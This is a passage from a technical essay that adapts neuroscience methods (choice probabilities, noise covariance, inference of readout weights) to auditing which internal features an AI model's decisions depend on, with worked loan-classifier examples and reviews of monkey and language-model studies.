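The mistakes also fit the theory. As the evidence got stronger, Qwen's logit difference grew on correct answers but shrank on mistakes. We would expect this if irrelevant details act like noise, because they can cause a mistake only by outweighing the evidence, and they usually outweigh strong evidence only narrowly. The same pattern appeared in every combination of model and simple visual task that the experimenters analysed except Gemma 3 on the contrast task, where the logit difference on mistakes stayed flat.

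### Response bias and harder tasks

In the size task, Qwen was biased against answering "below". According to the fitted curve, it would give that answer only about 12.5% of the time when the circles were the same size, and the lower circle's radius had to be about 6% larger for it to answer "below" half the time. Gemma 3 had a similar bias and was right only 61% of the time. Gemma 4 was close to chance, at 51%, so the experimenters left its results out.

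Such a bias matters when choosing inputs for a covariation study. If the two circles were equal, Qwen would give too few "below" answers for an efficient comparison, so the researcher should use circle sizes for which the model's answers split evenly. Kumaran and colleagues similarly measured strength in the shape task from each model's own boundary between angular and round. Bias also makes correctness a poor substitute for choice, because a model that favours "above" can make mistakes with a large logit difference whenever the lower circle is slightly bigger. CP avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

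The results were weaker for complex visual reasoning. The experimenters showed Qwen and Gemini pictures of simple three-dimensional objects and asked whether two groups contained equal numbers or whether a certain object was present. They made the task harder by blurring the pictures. The logit difference still improved predictions of correctness, raising the area under the ROC curve by 0.029 to 0.072 over predictions from blur alone. But when the models answered incorrectly, the logit difference no longer shrank as the pictures became clearer. It stayed about the same in three of the four analyses and grew in the fourth, Qwen's counting task.

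One explanation is that the logit difference doesn't act as a simple decision variable in these tasks. Another is that blur is the wrong measure of evidence, since it removes information without favouring either answer. Kumaran and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. The second seems plausible, because equally blurred pictures can contain very different evidence about the question.

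Gemini wrote out its reasoning before answering. Once a model has stated its answer in the text, the logit difference becomes extreme and no longer distinguishes close decisions from easy ones, so the experimenters cut the reasoning off at 90% of its length and asked for an answer there. Accuracy did not differ significantly from accuracy after the full reasoning. Each trial still had its own reasoning as well as its own image, so the variation between trials could have come from either.

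These experiments support using irrelevant input variation in place of neural noise, at least for simple tasks. They don't identify which features the decision depends on. The logit difference, computed at the end, combines the contributions of every feature the model uses, so it could predict correctness equally well in two models that rely on different features. Kumaran and colleagues describe their evidence as behavioural and leave the internal representations to later work. The obvious extension is to record the model's activations on the same images and calculate each feature's choice correlation at a single strength of evidence.

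### The cost of nuisance variation

An experimenter who varies the input in irrelevant ways holds fixed only the property they chose. In the contrast task, the grain might form a bright cluster in the right-hand patch. If this raises both the activation of a brightness feature and the model's estimate of the patch's contrast, the feature's activation will covary with the answer "right" even if the decision doesn't depend on the feature.

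The earlier example of affluent-sounding prose, which raises both the income and postcode activations, shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that across many wordings of one borderline application, the activations vary around their averages as follows:

income = w + u
postcode = w + v,

where w is the effect of affluent wording on both features, and u and v are the effects of other details that change only one of them. Let w, u and v vary independently, each with a variance of 1. In network A, where the logit difference is 2 × income, postcode has a choice correlation of 0.5 although the network doesn't use it. That is more than four times the value for the average cell in the motion experiments. In network B, which does use postcode, the correlation is 0.76. If the auditor compares only wordings that sound equally affluent, w no longer varies. The correlation then falls to zero in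 network A but remains at 0.45 in network B.

This remedy works only if the auditor knows which property of the wording to hold fixed. *The implications of perception as probabilistic inference for correlated neural variability* (2014) describes a tool from vision research called the classification image, which is the average stimulus before one choice minus the average stimulus before the other. The auditor could make a similar comparison with text by counting how often each phrase appears in approved and refused wordings. Phrases that are more frequent in one group are candidates for the hidden common cause, and the auditor can hold them fixed or include them in the regression. However, this check covers only the properties that someone thinks to measure.

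It can also be unclear which properties are irrelevant. Kumaran and colleagues asked Qwen which of two cities had the larger population and treated the ratio of the populations as the strength of evidence. Qwen was right only 61.8% of the time, but among pairs with similar ratios, larger logit differences still went with more correct answers. The pairs also differed in all the other information the model had about the cities, including how famous they were. If a feature that tracks fame covaried with the answer, the model might be using fame to estimate population, or it might recall the populations of famous cities differently without using the fame feature.

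A nuisance variable can also have a larger effect than the features under study. Wasson and colleagues gave five language models pairs of short stories about moral violations and asked which was worse. They used the choices to work out how each model ranked moral principles. Reversing the order of the stories in each pair changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons. If a researcher mixed both orders in a covariation study, the effect of order might hide the smaller effects of features that represent the moral content. Treating the two orders as separate inputs would be safer.

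Researchers can partly guard against confounding by using several unrelated kinds of variation. If the postcode activation covaries with approval when the auditor changes the wording, and also when they reorder the form or add spelling mistakes, a single property such as affluent wording is a less likely explanation. But this protection fails if the network computes the postcode and income activations from the same earlier features, because the two may then move together whatever the auditor varies.

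## From covariation back to readout weights

If the income and postcode activations are correlated, an auditor who has recorded both can measure the correlation and account for it. The auditor first works out how readout weights produce choice correlations under the standard model of a decision, then reverses the calculation to recover the weights.

### From weights to choice probabilities

In the standard model, the decision variable d is a weighted sum of the feature activations r₁, r₂, …, rₙ on a trial:

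d = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

or d = w·r for short, where w is the list of readout weights. The model chooses A when d exceeds a threshold. Across trials of the same input condition, the activations vary with noise covariance Σ, a table in which the entry Σⱼₖ is the covariance of features j and k. The diagonal entries Σₖₖ are the features' variances.

A feature covaries with d through its own weight and also through the weights of every feature it moves with. Its covariance with d is

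(Σw)ₖ = Σₖ₁w₁ + Σₖ₂w₂ + … + Σₖₙwₙ.

Dividing this by the standard deviations of the feature and of d gives the choice correlation,

cₖ = (Σw)ₖ / √(Σₖₖ × wᵀΣw),

where wᵀΣw is the variance of d.

Suppose a third version of the loan classifier, network C, has three features and computes d as 1 × income + 0.5 × savings + 0 × postcode. Each activation has a variance of 1. Affluent-sounding wording raises both income and postcode, which gives them a correlation of 0.8, while savings varies independently. The covariance of postcode with d is 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 0.8. The variance of d is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, so its standard deviation is about 1.118, and the choice correlation of postcode is 0.8 / 1.118, or about 0.72.

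*Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability* (2013) supplies the link from these correlations to CPs. If the choices split evenly, and the activation and d jointly follow a bell curve,

CP = 1/2 + (2/π) arctan(c / √(2 − c²)).

We can derive this formula by taking two random trials and asking how often the first ends in A, the second ends in B, and the first has the higher activation. This happens when the first trial's d minus the threshold, the threshold minus the second trial's d, and the first trial's activation minus the second's are all positive. The difference in activation has a correlation of c/√2 with each of the other two quantities, which are independent of each other. For three normally distributed quantities with these correlations, the chance that all are positive is 1/8 + arcsin(c/√2) / 2π. Dividing by 1/4, the chance that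 the first trial ends in A and the second in B, gives 1/2 + (2/π) arcsin(c/√2), which is an equivalent form of the formula.

For network C the results are as follows.

| Feature | Readout weight | Choice correlation | CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Savings | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Postcode | 0 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

An auditor who ranked the features by CP would put postcode above savings, although postcode has no effect on any decision.

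These CPs are much larger than those in the brain because only two features determine the decision. The formula also quantifies Parker's argument that cells in a large population predict the choice mainly because they fluctuate together. If 10,000 independent features counted equally, each would have a choice correlation of 0.01 and a CP of about 0.505. If every pair of them had a correlation of 0.01, the choice correlation would rise to 0.10 and the CP to about 0.545, close to the average in the motion experiments. About 99% of each feature's covariance with the decision would then come from its correlations with the other features.

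### Working backwards

The researcher can measure each feature's covariance with d, and these covariances equal Σw. Multiplying them by the inverse of Σ therefore gives w. In network C, this amounts to solving two equations for income and postcode:

w(income) + 0.8 × w(postcode) = 1
0.8 × w(income) + w(postcode) = 0.8.

The only solution is a weight of 1 for income and 0 for postcode. Savings doesn't covary with the other features, so its covariance of 0.5 is also its weight. In effect, the inversion compares trials with the same income activation, and on those trials postcode is unrelated to the decision.

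The same calculation distinguishes networks A and B when affluent wording affects both features. It gives weights of 2 and 0 for income and postcode in network A, and 2 and 1 in network B. The auditor doesn't have to know that affluent wording links the features, as long as both activations are in the record.

If only the final answers are available, the researcher can convert each CP to a choice correlation, multiply it by the feature's standard deviation, and then apply the inverse of Σ. For network C this gives 0.89, 0.45 and 0, which are the correct weights up to a common scale. The researcher can't recover the scale from choices, because doubling every weight and the threshold would leave every choice unchanged. If the logit difference is available, ordinary multiple regression of it on the features gives the weights, including their scale. Wohrer and Machens (2015) note in *On the Number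 of Neurons and Time Scale of Integration* that in brains too, any standard regression method could estimate the weights if experimenters could record the entire population along with the behaviour.

### When a feature is missing

Now suppose the auditor of network C didn't record income. Savings and postcode are uncorrelated, so the inversion makes no correction and returns weights of 0.5 for savings and 0.8 for postcode. Postcode appears to matter more than any other recorded feature.

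In general, the weight of a missing feature is misattributed to the recorded features that predict it. The best linear prediction of income from postcode in network C is 0.8 × postcode, so postcode's estimated weight includes 0.8 times income's weight. Neuroscientists can rarely rule out this error. Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018) point out in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* that information relevant to a decision may be spread over several brain areas, so choice correlations in one area may depend on activity in another.

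The logit difference provides a partial check on the weights. In a deterministic network with a linear readout, a complete set of features would account for all of its variance. Savings and postcode together account for only 71% in network C, so either a feature is missing or the readout isn't linear. But a small shortfall wouldn't prove that the weights are right. If income and postcode had a correlation of 0.99, savings and postcode would account for more than 98% of the variance, and postcode would receive a weight of 0.99.

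### Errors in the noise covariance

The inversion also depends on an accurate estimate of Σ. If the auditor of network C recorded all three features but estimated the correlation between income and postcode as 0.9 instead of 0.8, the inferred weights would be 1.47 for income and −0.53 for postcode. The auditor might then report that wealthy postcodes count against applicants. An estimate of 0.7 would give postcode a weight of 0.20.

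Neuroscientists often have to estimate Σ from pairs of cells recorded in different sessions. A population of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million distinct covariances, and Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues note that the number of covariances grows faster than the number of measurements. They also describe a kind of shared noise that arises when a large group of cortical neurons receives its input from a smaller group and inherits any noise in that input. If the inherited noise has the same effect on the neurons as a real change in the stimulus, adding more neurons can't average it away. Such noise can limit an animal's accuracy even when its contribution to each covariance is too small to measure reliably.

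Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues suggest concentrating on the strongest patterns of shared variation, which take less data to estimate. They argue that these patterns must matter to the decision, because a readout dominated by weak patterns would produce choice correlations too small to measure. But an auditor may need the weak patterns. In network C, the strongest pattern is income and postcode rising together, with a variance of 1.8. The pattern in which one rises as the other falls has a variance of only 0.2. Only the differences between income and postcode can show which one the network uses, so if the auditor ignores the weaker pattern, the inversion gives both the same weight, 0.5.

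The loss matters less for comparing whole brain areas, which was the main aim of Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues. But their conclusions still depended on the assumed structure of the shared noise. They combined choice correlations with the effects of inactivating each area, and found that the monkey data were consistent with the brain giving area VIP either too much weight or too little, depending on that assumption.

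### Shared noise or selective readout

Gu and colleagues tried to find out whether shared noise or readout weights explain a puzzling pattern in area MSTd. Cells there respond to both visual and vestibular (balance) cues about the monkey's heading, the direction in which it is moving. Congruent cells prefer the same heading for both senses, while opposite cells prefer opposite headings. When monkeys judged their heading by the vestibular sense, opposite cells tended to have CPs above 0.5. When the monkeys used vision, the same cells tended to have CPs below 0.5, as if extra firing favoured the heading to which the cell responded least.

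The simulations compared two explanations. In the pure-correlation model, opposite cells have a readout weight of zero but share noise with congruent cells that have the same vestibular preference. In the selective-decoding model, the two groups share no noise, and an opposite cell's firing counts as evidence for its preferred vestibular heading even in the visual task. Both models reproduced the pattern. In a version based on the tuning of 129 recorded cells, the pure-correlation model gave opposite cells average CPs of 0.62 in the vestibular task and 0.37 in the visual task, although they had no influence on the simulated decisions.

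Gu and colleagues also tried a hybrid model in which opposite cells both shared noise with congruent cells and had some weight. Its CPs looked much like those of the pure-correlation model, so the weights seemed to have little effect. Network C shows why this can happen. Raising the weight of postcode from 0 to 0.2 increases its CP only from 0.84 to 0.88. If postcode were uncorrelated with income, the same change would increase its CP from 0.50 to 0.58. Postcode would have a CP of 0.78 even with a weight of −0.2, so a CP above 0.5 does not imply a positive weight.

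Gu and colleagues could not decide between the models from CPs alone, so they compared the models with other data from the monkeys. The most direct evidence came from noise correlations in 127 pairs of cells. The correlations depended on how similar the two cells' tuning was for both senses, as the selective-decoding model assumes, and not on vestibular tuning alone. The models also made different predictions for trials that combined visual and vestibular cues. Under the pure-correlation model, the CPs of opposite cells should have formed separate clusters above and below 0.5, but the recorded CPs formed a single cluster around 0.5.

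The monkeys' accuracy also favored the selective-decoding model. The smallest heading angle they could reliably distinguish was about 2.0° by the vestibular sense and 2.1° by vision. The selective-decoding model predicted 2.3° and 2.4°, and the pure-correlation model predicted 2.2° and 1.2°. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gu and colleagues could adjust the weight of opposite cells in the selective-decoding model until its two thresholds matched. But the same weight also produced roughly the right CPs. Together the results suggest that opposite cells contribute to the monkeys' decisions, though less than congruent cells do. Gu and colleagues needed measurements of the noise to reach that conclusion, as we would expect from the formula for choice correlation.

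### The pattern that an optimal readout produces

If a decision uses its features optimally, we can predict their choice correlations without knowing Σ. Optimal here means that the weights give the most accurate estimate of the evidence that any weighted sum of the features could give. Let f′ₖ be the change in feature k's average activation for each unit of evidence. The optimal weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹f′. The covariances of the features with d are then proportional to ΣΣ⁻¹f′, which is just f′, so the noise covariance cancels. The result is

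cₖ = sensitivity of feature k / sensitivity of the whole decision,

where sensitivity is the change in the average for each unit of evidence, divided by the standard deviation at a fixed level of evidence.

Yang and colleagues stress that this test is practical because experimenters can record neurons one at a time and don't need to measure how they vary together. In *How Can Single Sensory Neurons Predict Behavior?*, Pitkow (2015) reports choice correlations consistent with near-optimal readout in monkeys judging their heading, both in area MSTd and in the vestibular and cerebellar nuclei, which are deeper in the brain. Britten and colleagues also observed that more sensitive MT cells tend to have higher CPs, as expected if the readout is optimal.

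A researcher could run the same test on an AI model. In the contrast task of Kumaran and colleagues, for example, the researcher could vary the contrast difference to measure the sensitivity of each feature and of the logit difference, then compare these sensitivities with the choice correlations at a fixed contrast difference. Yang and colleagues identify a case in which the test is inconclusive. Irrelevant variation in the stimulus can cancel out a neuron's average response to the evidence, so its sensitivity and choice correlation are both zero even though the neuron is informative when a nonlinear readout combines it with others.

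Passing the test is evidence about the readout as a whole, but it doesn't show which features have weight. Suppose that in network C one unit of creditworthiness raises the average income activation by 1, savings by 0.5 and postcode by 0.8. The optimal weights are then 1, 0.5 and 0, because postcode adds nothing to what income already provides. The sensitivity of postcode is 0.8 and that of the decision is 1.12. Their ratio is 0.72, which is exactly postcode's choice correlation. An unused feature can therefore fit the optimal pattern perfectly. This makes the MT data weaker evidence than they seemed that a larger CP indicates a larger weight, since sensitive cells can have high CPs whether or not the brain reads them. Area VIP may be a real example. Pitkow reports that its choice correlations are particularly large, although the area doesn't appear to influence behaviour.

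CP can also miss a feature that the decisions depend on. Suppose the postcode activation varies only with the wording, not with creditworthiness. The optimal weights are then 2.78 for income, 0.5 for savings and −2.22 for postcode. By subtracting the postcode activation, the network cancels some of the effect that affluent wording has on income. The two contributions to postcode's covariance with d, 0.8 × 2.78 through income and −2.22 through its own weight, also cancel, so its CP is exactly 0.5. A screen based on CP would discard postcode, even though removing its activation from the network would change many decisions. The inversion would recover postcode's weight correctly, but only if the researcher had kept it in the list of features.

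### A test on a network with a known readout

In an animal, nobody knows the true weights, so experimenters can't check whether a method recovers them. Wohrer and Machens simulated a network of 5,000 spiking neurons, which models brain tissue and is not a trained AI system, and built the readout themselves, so they knew its true weights. To make a decision, the readout combined the activity of 80 neurons over a 50-millisecond window ending 100 milliseconds into the trial, added random noise, and compared the result with a threshold.

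The analysis used an amount of data that a real experiment might produce, with 15 simulated sessions that each included recordings from 170 randomly chosen neurons and 180 repetitions of each of three stimuli. Most of the 80 neurons in the readout would be missing from any one session, so the method didn't estimate individual weights. It assumed that the decision comes from an optimal readout of some group of neurons and doesn't depend on the rest, and it fitted the group size and timing to the data.

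Accuracy alone can't determine the size of the group, because reading more neurons and reading them for longer both make decisions more accurate. The timing of the choice signals helps separate the two, since neurons covary with the decision most strongly around the time they are read. If the readout were optimal over the whole population, each neuron's covariance with the choice would be exactly proportional to its response to the stimulus. A readout from a smaller group produces scatter around this line, and the amount of scatter also indicates how small the group is.

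The method recovered the 50-millisecond window and its end point. It estimated 60 neurons in the group instead of 80, and added noise of 0.25 instead of 1 in units of the stimulus. Wohrer and Machens attribute these errors to the scatter, which was the hardest quantity to measure, and the true values were within one standard deviation of the estimates. This is a good result for such limited recordings. But the simulated readout followed the model that the analysis assumed, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on a brain that weights its neurons differently.

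According to Wohrer and Machens, if experimenters record fewer neurons at once than the decision depends on, they can't estimate how many it depends on without assumptions about the unrecorded population. If they record every neuron on enough trials, the equations determine each weight, and a poor fit would show that the linear model is wrong.

### What full access to a model solves

Recording every unit in a layer of an AI model, at every token, removes the problem of missing features, because in a standard language model these activations determine everything the later layers compute. It also reduces the problem of estimating Σ. If the logit difference is exactly a weighted sum of the recorded activations, and the researcher calculates all the covariances from the same trials, any chance error in Σ also appears in the covariances with the logit difference, and the two errors cancel. Regression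 then gives the exact weights with only slightly more trials than features, as long as the features vary independently enough. The errors don't cancel if the researcher has only CPs or estimates Σ from different trials.

In the last layer of the loan classifier, the weights are network parameters, so the researcher can read them directly. Inference is more useful in earlier layers, where many steps separate a feature from the answer. However, these steps are usually nonlinear, so a single weight can only approximate a feature's effect over the range in which the activations vary.

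The researcher should also avoid mixing features from different stages of the computation. Suppose an early postcode feature affects the loan decision only by raising a "neighbourhood risk" feature in a later layer. A regression that includes both will give all the weight to the later feature. Yet the early feature is also used, because changing it would change the decision. A readout weight describes a feature's contribution relative to the other features in the list, and it has a clear meaning only if they all come from a single stage.

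### What redundant features leave unsolved

Even with full access, the weights of two features can't be recovered separately if the features never vary separately. If income and postcode had a correlation of 1 in network C, weights of 1 and 0 would predict the same logit difference on every trial as weights of 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5, and Σ would have no inverse. With a correlation of 0.99 the inverse exists, but if the decision variable is noisy, the standard errors of the estimated weights are about seven times as large as they would be for uncorrelated features.

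Too little variation in the inputs has the same effect. Activations from 1,000 trials can vary in at most 999 independent ways, so the earlier screen of 10,000 features would leave infinitely many sets of weights that fit equally well. Twenty paraphrases allow only 19, however many times the researcher runs each one. Standard statistical remedies choose among these sets by adding a preference that comes from the method, not the network. Ridge regression, which favours small weights, would divide the weight equally between two identical features. Lasso, which favours few non-zero weights, might give it all to either one.

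Overlapping features create a further difficulty, which more trials can't remove. Researchers often study more directions than a layer has units. If they study 10,000 directions in a layer with 4,000 units, the activations along those directions are all combinations of the same 4,000 numbers. Suppose the list of features for network C also includes affluence, equal to income plus postcode. The decision variable can then be written as either income + 0.5 × savings or affluence − postcode + 0.5 × savings. Both formulas are exactly correct, but postcode has a weight of 0 in the first and −1 in the second. The auditor must therefore specify which other features to hold fixed before asking for postcode's weight.

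Even when the weights of single features are uncertain, the data may determine the combined weight of a group. If income and postcode nearly always rise together, the auditor can still estimate accurately how much the logit difference changes when both rise by one unit, because the trials contain plenty of joint variation. The auditor could reasonably report that the decision depends on the pair. To divide the weight between them, the auditor needs trials in which one changes without the other. If no rewording of the application produces such trials, the auditor has to change one of the features directly inside the network.

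## What must be assumed about the decision threshold

The calculation that recovers readout weights from CPs assumes that the decision variable is a weighted sum, that the model compares it with one fixed threshold, and that the answers split evenly. An uneven split needs only a small correction. But if the decision rule has a different form from the one assumed, the calculation can miss a feature that fully determines the decision.

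### How the choice rate changes the measurements

A threshold sorts runs into two groups and discards all other information about the decision variable. The loan classifier approves an application whether the logit difference is 0.01 or 5. If a feature varies with the logit difference, its average activation will differ between approved and refused runs, but the size of that difference also depends on where the threshold is.

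Suppose the logit difference follows a bell curve across many wordings of one application. If the classifier approves half of them, the approved runs average 0.80 standard deviations above the overall mean and the refused runs average 0.80 below it, a gap of 1.60. If it approves 90%, the approved runs average only 0.20 above the mean because they include most of the distribution. The refused runs all come from the lower tail and average 1.75 below the mean, so the gap is 1.95. The average value of a feature with choice correlation c differs between approved and refused runs by c times this gap, measured in the feature's own standard deviations. Its CP is therefore further from 0.5 at 90% approval than at 50%, even though its relation to the logit difference is the same.

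Haefner derived the size of this effect for the standard model:

CP ≈ 1/2 + 0.45 × c × h(p), where h(p) = exp(−z²/2) / (4p(1 − p)).

Here p is the choice rate, and a fraction p of the area under a standard bell curve lies below z. The factor h(p) is 1 when choices split evenly and about 1.22 when the model chooses A 90% of the time. In Haefner's simulations, the approximation was off by less than 0.5% for choice rates up to 90%. Chicharro and colleagues later found an exact formula and showed that it holds whether a cell influences the decision or receives feedback from it.

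The ordinary correlation between a feature and the binary answer instead falls as the answers become less evenly split. It equals the choice correlation multiplied by the correlation between the decision variable and the answer, which is about 0.80 at an even split and 0.58 at a choice rate of 90%. For a feature with a choice correlation of 0.3, the measures change as follows.

| Choice rate | h(p) | CP | Correlation with the answer |
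|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 70% | 1.04 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 1.22 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| 95% | 1.36 | 0.68 | 0.14 |

An auditor comparing a lenient version of the classifier with a balanced one could find postcode either more or less closely tied to approval, depending on the measure. CP measures how far apart the two groups are, however few trials one of them contains, while the correlation also depends on how rare the less common answer is. Although CP is higher at 90%, the feature is harder to detect there than at an even split. CP's distance from 0.5 grows by a factor of only 1.22 while its standard error grows by 1.67, so the researcher needs almost twice as many trials.

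To compare CPs at different choice rates, the researcher can divide each CP's distance from 0.5 by h(p). A CP of 0.60 at a choice rate of 90% then corresponds to 0.58 at an even split. Haefner suggests making this correction before combining CPs from several stimulus conditions. The correction makes almost no difference for choice rates between 30% and 70%.

### A test on recordings from area MT

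The factor also provides a test of the threshold model. If a continuous decision variable links a cell to the choice, and the cell's choice correlation stays constant, its CP should be closest to 0.5 when choices split evenly and move away from 0.5 as either choice becomes more common. Chicharro and colleagues looked for this pattern in the MT recordings of Britten and colleagues. They analysed cells with CPs above and below 0.5 separately because the model predicts that, as choices become less balanced, CPs rise in the first group and fall in the second, and these changes would partly cancel in an average.

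Of the 107 cells with a usable estimate in every range of choice rates, 74 had an average CP above 0.5, and their CPs rose as predicted when one choice became more common. To check that this wasn't an artefact of having few trials of the rarer choice, Chicharro and colleagues generated 8,000 artificial data sets with the same numbers of each choice but a constant CP. A rise as large as the real one was rare in these data sets (p = 0.0006). The other 33 cells showed no significant change (p = 0.26). Looser criteria that admitted 171 cells gave similar results.

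The missing effect in the 33 cells is weak evidence against the model, because there were fewer of these cells and their CPs were closer to 0.5, which made the predicted change smaller. The positive result is also less decisive than its p-value suggests. The CPs rose by more than the threshold alone would predict, so something else must have changed with the stimulus. Chicharro and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they can't distinguish a threshold effect from a similarly shaped change in choice correlation with these data.

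CPs also increased more when the motion was in a cell's preferred direction than in the opposite direction. Much of this difference came from one group of cells, whose CPs rose for preferred motion and fell for opposite motion. Chicharro and colleagues attribute the pattern to trial-to-trial fluctuations in gain, a factor that multiplies the responses of many cells at once.

A variant of the loan classifier shows how gain can have this effect. Suppose its logit difference is income − debts, and more detailed wording multiplies both activations by the same factor, g. For an applicant with an income activation of 3g and a debts activation of 2g, the logit difference is g, so it rises with the income activation. For an applicant with an income activation of 2g and a debts activation of 3g, the logit difference is −g, so it falls as the income activation rises. Income has a readout weight of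 1 for both applicants, but its choice correlation is 1 for the first and −1 for the second because the noise covariance differs between them.

In the MT data, cells with more variable gain should have had more lopsided CPs. The predicted and observed slopes were correlated within the lopsided group (r = 0.58), but they showed no clear relation in the remaining cells with CPs above 0.5 (r = 0.15). The predicted slopes averaged 0.034 and the observed ones 0.002. Chicharro and colleagues attribute this mismatch to simplifications in their model, which assumes a single gain for the whole population and an optimal readout. Gain probably contributes to the pattern, but the model doesn't explain the size of the observed slopes.

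Someone studying an AI model should therefore estimate the noise covariance separately for each input. A covariance pooled over strong and weak applicants would average the two opposite relations in the example and could give the wrong weights.

### Thresholds that move between trials

If the threshold θ varies from trial to trial, choices depend on d − θ, and a feature can covary with them by tracking θ instead of d. Suppose θ varies independently of d, with half its standard deviation. A feature that perfectly tracks θ would then have a choice correlation of magnitude 0.45, as large as that of savings in network C, without carrying any evidence about the applicant.

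Covariation alone can't show whether a model uses a feature that tracks its decision threshold, because that depends on why the feature tracks it. If a "be lenient" feature lowers the threshold, changing the feature would change some decisions, so the model uses it even though it isn't evidence. If the feature and the threshold only respond to the same earlier event, changing the feature would not change any decisions.

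Biases of this kind occur in animals. *Modulation of neural responses in inferotemporal cortex* describes monkeys classifying an ambiguous image as one of two pictures. In sessions where a monkey was biased towards the picture that drove a cell more strongly, the cells' activity was related to the choice before the image appeared, with an average CP of 0.544, so it presumably reflected the monkey's expectation. In *Perceptual decisions are biased toward relevant prior choices*, observers' judgements of location shifted towards their earlier choices. The shift didn't occur when observers saw the same sequence of locations without judging them, so it came from the choices and not from the earlier stimuli.

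Slow drift can have a similar effect. *Initial conditions combine with sensory evidence to induce decision-related dynamics* cites studies in which both neural activity and behaviour changed over several hours, probably independently of the evidence. In its own recordings from monkeys' premotor cortex, activity before the stimulus was unrelated to the eventual choice. The paper suggests this was because the experimenters randomly varied the arrangement of the response targets, so the monkeys had no reason to plan a movement in advance. However, the V2 results of Lueckmann and colleagues show that moving thresholds don't explain every CP.

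Earlier answers in a conversation can bias an AI model's later answers. A model can also have a standing bias, such as Qwen's reluctance to answer "below" in the circle task. When a model picks the option with the higher logit, the threshold is always zero, so anything that biases the model towards approval must appear in the logit difference. A regression on the logit difference will therefore give weight both to features that carry evidence and to features that only bias the answer.

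The auditor could randomise the response format, so that "1" stands for approval in half the runs and for refusal in the other half. If a feature goes with approval under both codings, it isn't just tracking a preference for the token "1". It could still reflect a general leniency that has nothing to do with the applicant. To test for that, the auditor would have to check whether the feature responds to the applicant's finances.

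A threshold can also change in a way that favours neither answer. According to the review *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making*, recordings from monkeys' area LIP show that pressure to respond quickly adds activity for both alternatives, whatever the evidence, so the monkeys need less evidence to commit to either one. A model that reasons in writing might have a feature that controls how soon it stops and answers. Changing that feature could change the answer by cutting the reasoning short, yet its CP might be 0.5 because stopping early favours neither option overall.

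### Detection and decisions with several options

Refusals often resemble detection more than comparison. A model might refuse a request if its features for harmful content are active enough, without weighing them against a second set of features. Without that second set, shared fluctuations affect CP differently. Haefner compared two readouts. The first subtracts the average activity of one large group of neurons from that of another, and the second checks the average activity of a single group against a fixed threshold.

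Suppose every pair of features has a correlation of 0.2 because longer prompts raise all activations together. In the comparison between two groups, the shared rise cancels and CPs stay close to 0.5. In the detection task it doesn't cancel, so CPs are about 0.70 both for features in the group and for features outside it, which also rise with prompt length. Researchers looking for the causes of refusals should therefore expect many more unused features with high CPs than in a balanced two-way choice, unless they hold prompt length and similar nuisance variables fixed. Haefner notes that nobody knows which readout the brain uses for detection.

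With three or more options, there is no single decision variable. Suppose the loan classifier can approve an application, refuse it or refer it to a human, and always picks the option with the highest logit. One feature sets the "refer" logit and doesn't affect the other two. The classifier's runs fall into four equally common kinds.

| "Approve" logit | "Refuse" logit | "Refer" logit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
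| 3 | 1 | 0 | Approve |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Refer |

If the auditor compares only approved and refused runs, the "refer" feature has a CP of 0.75, so it appears to favour approval even though it doesn't affect whether the "approve" logit exceeds the "refuse" logit. This happens because a high "refer" logit turns runs that would otherwise have been refused into referrals, which the comparison excludes. The auditor can avoid this error by correlating the feature with the "approve" logit minus the "refuse" logit across all four kinds of run, including referrals, which gives a correlation of zero. The feature does covary with the difference between the "refer" and "refuse" logits, which correctly shows its role.

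Experiments on language models suggest that behaviour with several options can be hard to summarise by a simple rule. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. The rate of "1" answers was close to a step function of the requested probability. When asked for "1" 45% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it in 2 of 100 calls, and all seven other models tested also switched sharply near 50%. With three options, the models no longer consistently gave the answer with the highest requested probability. In one condition, models were asked for "0" half the time, "1" 40% of the time and "2" the rest. A highest-probability rule would always give "0", but the rate of "0" answers ranged from 0% to 100% across five models.

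Yang and Zhang recorded only answers, not logits, but their results show why a borderline input can be hard to find. At a requested probability of 50%, models favoured certain words and often the first option, though Gemini's preferences disappeared at 49%. A researcher studying a borderline decision would have to work very close to the threshold, where small biases have the most influence.

### Rules that aren't a weighted sum

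A threshold on a weighted sum gives one answer when the sum is high and the other when it is low. Suppose the loan classifier instead refuses applications in which the requested amount is unusually large or unusually small for the applicant. One feature's activation is zero for a typical amount, positive for a large one and negative for a small one, and the classifier refuses whenever that activation is far enough from zero.

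If the activation varies symmetrically around zero, half the refused runs have very high activations and half have very low ones, with the approved runs in between. The feature's CP is then 0.5, and the choice correlation between its activation and any measure of distance from zero is 0. Yet this feature decides every case, and setting it to zero would turn every refusal into an approval. Collecting more trials wouldn't help, and neither would the inversion that recovers weights, because it detects only linear relations.

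The relation reappears when the activation isn't centred on zero. For example, the decision variable might be the square of the activation, with higher values favouring refusal. The feature's choice correlation is then 0.94 for an application whose activation averages two standard deviations above zero, and −0.94 for one whose activation averages two standard deviations below. A correlation that changes sign between inputs can therefore suggest such a rule, although fluctuations in gain can also change the sign.

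A decision can also depend on a combination of features that are individually uninformative. Suppose the classifier approves an application exactly when the region in the applicant's address matches the region on a bank statement. If the two regions vary independently between "north" and "south", neither is related to approval on its own. If north is coded as 1 and south as −1, the product of the two values determines the decision.

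Yang and colleagues propose measuring the choice correlations of nonlinear statistics, such as the square of each activation and the product of each pair. In their simulations, a linear readout produced strong choice correlations for single activations and none beyond chance for products. A quadratic readout produced the opposite pattern. They also trained an artificial network, with two hidden layers of 30 units, to decode simulated neural responses. Squares, products and cubic terms were enough to show that its readout was nearly optimal, even though the network didn't compute those terms explicitly.

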